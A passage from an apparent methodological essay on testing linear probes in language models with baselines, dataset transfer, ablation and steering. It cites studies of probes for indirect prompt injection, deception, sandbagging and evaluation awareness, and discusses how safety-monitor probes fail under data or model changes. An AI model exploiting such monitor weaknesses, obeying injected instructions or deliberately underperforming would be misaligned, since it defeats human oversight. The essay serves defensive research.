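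That fall was almost inevitable. The benchmark determines the label, so the regression subtracts each class's own average. Once the class averages are equal, logistic regression has nothing to learn, as in the hallucination experiment of Lee and colleagues. A model with three separate representations of reasoning would have produced the same result. Sahoo and colleagues concede that the subtraction may remove real signal, and leave to future work a version that subtracts only option count and response length.

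Their other evidence is also weaker than the claim in their title. They compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three kinds, and 42.5 per cent of the answers matched the intended kind. They call this marginal, but with 750 answers it is about five standard errors above chance. They also steered the model on at most 15 questions it had got wrong. Adding the difference between two class averages corrected 40.0 per cent of them, compared with an average of 31.7 per cent for 20 random directions. Five of the random directions did at least as well (p = 0.286). With so few questions, this test could easily miss a moderate effect.

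The study establishes that its design, which is common in research on reasoning, cannot distinguish reasoning from format. A norm-only or single-coordinate baseline would reveal this problem only if format happened to change the vectors' length or one coordinate. Testing the concept requires questions of all three kinds in the same format, as Sahoo and colleagues recommend.

### Malicious and meaningless banners

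Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, examined a probe for *indirect prompt injection*, an attack that plants instructions in material an AI agent reads. They replayed 80 recorded web tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes screenshots and text as input. In one step of each task, they inserted an attack as a banner on the screenshot, as text in the page's structure or as text returned by a tool. The probe received 107,520 numbers per step, from six layers and five ways of pooling tokens. On 20 held-out tasks, it separated steps with a malicious banner from unmodified steps at an AUROC of 0.998.

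They then kept the probe fixed and replaced the banner's contents, with the same position, font and colours on the same screenshot.

| Banner | AUROC against unmodified steps | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish with the same number of characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

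The probe detects gibberish as reliably as an attack and cannot rank one above the other. It does rank the malicious banner above the harmless instruction in 18 of the 20 tasks, which could suggest some sensitivity to meaning. But typography could explain both results, because the gibberish kept the attack's character set, punctuation and mix of capitals. The interval for the comparison with gibberish is also wide, from 0.327 to 0.647, and there were only five harmless texts. Li, Fan and Zhuang therefore reject both the claim that the probe detects malicious content and the claim that it does not respond to content.

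The original plan included only a weaker control, a harmless banner that also differed in colour and length. The probe hardly distinguished steps with this banner from unmodified steps, with an AUROC of 0.537. With only this control, the probe would have seemed specific to attacks.

For the two kinds of text attack, the probe scored 0.705 and 0.771, while a classifier given only four numbers scored 1.000. One of those numbers, the increase in prompt length over the unmodified version of the same step, is zero for every unmodified step and positive for every attack. The perfect score shows that the dataset is a poor test of content, but it does not show that the probe relies on length. A more informative comparison is with harmless inserted text of roughly similar length, which the probe tended to rank above the attacks (AUROCs of 0.355 and 0.362 for the attacks).

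Other controls ruled out simpler faults. A probe trained on shuffled labels fitted its training data perfectly but scored 0.492 on the test data. The original probe scored between 0.994 and 0.998 when the penalty on its weights was varied by five orders of magnitude.

The study also tested a statistic related to magnitude, the norm of the screenshot tokens' average vector divided by the norm of their deviations from that average. This ratio is not a norm-only baseline, because doubling every vector leaves it unchanged, but its AUROC alone was 0.634, far too low to explain the probe's 0.998. A probe can therefore greatly outperform a magnitude statistic and still not detect the concept it is named after.

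### Text baselines, edits and new datasets

A *text-only baseline* measures how well the text predicts the label without the network. The usual choice is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give less weight to words found in many texts. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used it to check probes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On Gemma-3-12B, the text baseline scored 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions, 0.01 to 0.03 below the activation probes. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports 0.97 from activations and 0.83 from TF-IDF, which doesn't capture that "not bad" is praise.

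*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it is more accurate than both a text classifier and always guessing the more common class. This rule is sensible, but even small gaps can matter when accuracy is near the ceiling, and the text classifier must work. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), the text baseline fell below 0.5 for the two largest models, which inflated the apparent benefit of using activations.

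Beating a text baseline rules out confounds that word counts capture, but not confounds from layout or word order. Editing the prompt can test for those directly. One independent researcher trained a probe for whether a model believed it was being monitored. The probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.50 when the researcher deleted one tag from the prompt. Deleting a random span of the same length made little difference.

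Testing a probe on a new dataset excludes confounds that exist only in the old one. Another independent researcher trained deception probes on five small models and three datasets. The probes averaged between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the dataset they were trained on, but 0.468 on the other datasets. Probes trained on role-playing scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), so they ranked most pairs of examples in the wrong order. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found a direction that scored 0.931 on one benchmark but had a median score of 0.485 across four.

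A probe that transfers well to a second dataset gives stronger evidence that it detects the concept than a high score on one dataset does, but transfer cannot rule out a confound that the datasets share. If positive examples have longer activation vectors in both datasets, a probe that measures only length can transfer well. Researchers should therefore repeat the norm-only baseline on each new dataset.

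A crossed design breaks the link between the label and a suspected confound. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used one to test probes meant to detect whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is under evaluation or in ordinary use. The standard training data pair benchmark questions with casual user requests. A probe trained on these data classified 94.5 per cent of user requests as evaluation after another model rewrote them in a benchmark format. It classified none of the conversational evaluation prompts as evaluation.

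Devbunova then trained a probe on both contexts in both formats. The error on rewritten user requests dropped to 7.2 per cent, and the probe recognised all the conversational evaluation prompts. A confounded probe is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept. This result is not conclusive either. The evaluation prompts came from different sources than the user requests, and every source appeared in both training and test data, so the probe could have learned to recognise the sources.

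### Removing what the probe reads

Even a probe that tracks the concept on every dataset might read information that the network never uses. *Ablation* tests this by removing the component of h along the probe's unit direction w while the model runs:

h′ = h − (w·h)w.

Researchers usually conclude that the model uses the information if removing the probe's direction changes the model's behaviour more than removing a random direction does. They usually conclude that it doesn't if nothing changes.

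Jiang (2026) challenges both conclusions in *Refit the Probe* with a simple example. Suppose an activation vector contains two copies of a label, h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first. Ablation leaves (0, y), and a new probe can recover the label from the second copy. The model's performance collapses if it reads the first copy, even though the label is still present. If it reads the second, ablation doesn't affect its performance, even though it relies on the label.

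Jiang's remedy is to train a new probe after the ablation. In small networks that track properties of a sequence, such as whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of ones so far, removing one direction left the new probe within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs.

He therefore removed one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe beat chance or he reached a limit. He compared the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random subspaces of the same size. The results showed that the near-zero effects of removing single directions had been misleading. On two of the three tasks, removing a single direction had reduced the accuracy above chance by at most 4.9 per cent. Removing the whole subspace reduced it by between 78 and 98 per cent in nine of ten combinations of network and task, while removing random subspaces reduced it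 by at most 3.9 per cent.

Only 4 of 16 runs on larger, pretrained models reached chance before the limit, and a non-linear copy of the label could survive in any of them. One small network still solved the task when a linear probe could no longer find the label.

I think a large drop after ablating one direction is still some evidence for the fifth premise, which is only that the network uses what the probe reads.

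 It does not show that the network would fail without the label, since another copy may remain.

If a probe's direction contains a massive activation, removing it changes the input of every later block and can damage the model on any task. The experiment therefore needs an unrelated task as a control, and random directions with as much variance as the probe's. Standardisation can have the opposite effect and produce a direction whose removal changes too little. Converting the probe's weights back to raw coordinates divides them by each coordinate's standard deviation, so the resulting direction may favour coordinates that hardly vary. In one of Jiang's pretrained models, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one, so the near-zero effect of removing it was meaningless.

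An independent researcher has proposed ablation as a routine check for safety probes, after testing directions for refusal and sycophancy in several model families. Nearly all the directions detected the behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and adding or subtracting them could change the behaviour, but ablating them often failed to reduce it. In Gemma-2, ablating the difference-of-means direction for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. After the researcher removed the largest source of variation within the classes and recomputed the direction, ablating it lowered the rate by 17 points, so the original direction probably contained a large confound.

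Retraining a probe after the ablation would not have exposed that confound, because removing the difference between two class means leaves any new linear probe at chance on the same data. If that difference mostly reflects a confound such as length, the ablation mostly removes length, and the model can still use the concept on other inputs.

A statistically significant probe still needs these tests. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ablated directions that predict when a model will give in to a user's pushback. Removing a direction with a score of 0.632 had no effect, even though it clearly beat shuffled labels. Removing one with a score of 0.710 also had no effect, but removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points.

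### Steering along a direction the model does not use

*Steering* adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activation vector. If this changes the model's behaviour as expected, the direction can influence the output, but the model may not normally use it.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this happens using a network with three hidden units. The input x sets h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero, so the network uses only the third. A probe that computes h₁ + h₂ still recovers x perfectly.

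With x = 1, the output is 1. Steering along the probe's direction by adding 1 to both h₁ and h₂ raises the output to 3, because the second unit is now active. Ablation is also misleading here. Removing the probe's direction changes (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to 0. Setting either of the first two units to zero separately shows that this result is misleading, because the output doesn't change.

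The same thing can happen in a language model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts that changing an MLP activation along one such direction reduced a measure of the model's preference between two answers by 46.7 per cent, while replacing the whole activation increased it by 8 per cent. A published reply argues that such effects can still be meaningful, but they are weak evidence about what the model does on its own.

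Steering strengths also need a common scale. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that the norm of the usual steering vectors was between 12 and 27 per cent of the activation's norm, depending on the model. They set the strength as a fraction of the activation's norm, and required that a concept's direction raise the probability of related words, that a contrasting concept's direction lower it, and that random directions do neither. These controls show that the effect is specific to the direction, but they don't exclude a dormant pathway. The best evidence that the model uses the concept therefore combines steering with ablating the separate parts and replacing the whole activation.

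### When a baseline matches the probe

A concept may still be present in the activations when a norm-only or single-coordinate baseline performs as well as the probe. The model may encode the concept in a single coordinate, as with the sentiment neuron. The activation norm may also encode the concept or at least indicate it, as *The Tell-Tale Norm* argues for reasoning.

The comparison may also fail to reveal a copy of the concept distributed across many coordinates. Suppose a dataset contains both the outlier coordinate of population A and the many small shifts of population C. The outlier alone scores 0.991, close to the 0.9994 of the best probe on all coordinates, but a new probe trained without the outlier still scores about 0.987. In population A alone, that probe would score 0.5.

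If a norm or single-coordinate baseline matches the probe's score, that score is not evidence for a distributed code, because one number would have produced it whether or not the rest of the vector contained anything about the concept. Claiming a distributed code then requires other evidence, such as a probe that succeeds without the coordinate or on norm-matched pairs.

The claim that a concept has a local code also needs separate evidence. Wu and colleagues found that the neurons most selective for a concept separated it by about six standard deviations on the data used to choose them but only about two on new data. Setting one of these neurons to a high value degraded the model's text without introducing the concept, while a direction spread over many coordinates did introduce it.

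### Probes as monitors

Someone who uses a probe to detect attacks or deception may not care how the network represents them. If vector length reliably identifies malicious prompts, a monitor can use it even if the model does not. This is a good defence of using a probe as a detector. For example, Kramár and colleagues found that probes complement text-based classifiers for cyber misuse, and that finding does not depend on any claim about distributed codes.

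The defence holds only while the relation the probe relies on persists in the data. The banner probe separated harmless banners in the attack's font and colours from unmodified steps almost as well as it separated malicious ones, so it could raise false alarms on ordinary websites with banners in that style. Kramár and colleagues also report that changes in the data remain difficult for probes and for the language-model classifiers they tested.

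A change in the model can break a monitor even if the probe's ranking of examples stays the same. Suppose an update makes every activation vector 5 per cent longer. In population B, where the classes differ in length, a threshold that used to flag 1 per cent of negatives would now flag about 11 per cent. In population C it would flag 1.1 per cent, and the AUROC would stay the same in both. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that, in released models, harmless updates changed the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold while AUROC changed little. Re-estimating that rate on trusted benign prompts caught most of the damaging updates, while checking AUROC missed most of them.

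### Wording that the results support

If both baselines score far below the probe but nobody has tested for confounds, the results support the claim that a linear probe separates the two sets of prompts and that neither vector length nor any single coordinate accounts for its score.

If the norm matches the probe and a probe on unit vectors scores near chance, the write-up should say that the label is linearly readable, but that the score reflects vector length and is not evidence of a distributed code. If a single coordinate matches the probe, the write-up should say that the label is linearly readable, but that the score can come from one coordinate and is not evidence of a distributed code.

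If the baselines are low and the probe also succeeds on matched examples and independently built datasets, it is reasonable to make the stronger claim that the activations contain linearly readable information that tracks the concept across these datasets, beyond the tested differences in length, format and wording.

A claim that the model uses this information needs evidence from an intervention. For example, one could write, "Removing this information impaired the model's performance on the concept more than removing random subspaces of the same size did, and a new linear probe could no longer recover the label."
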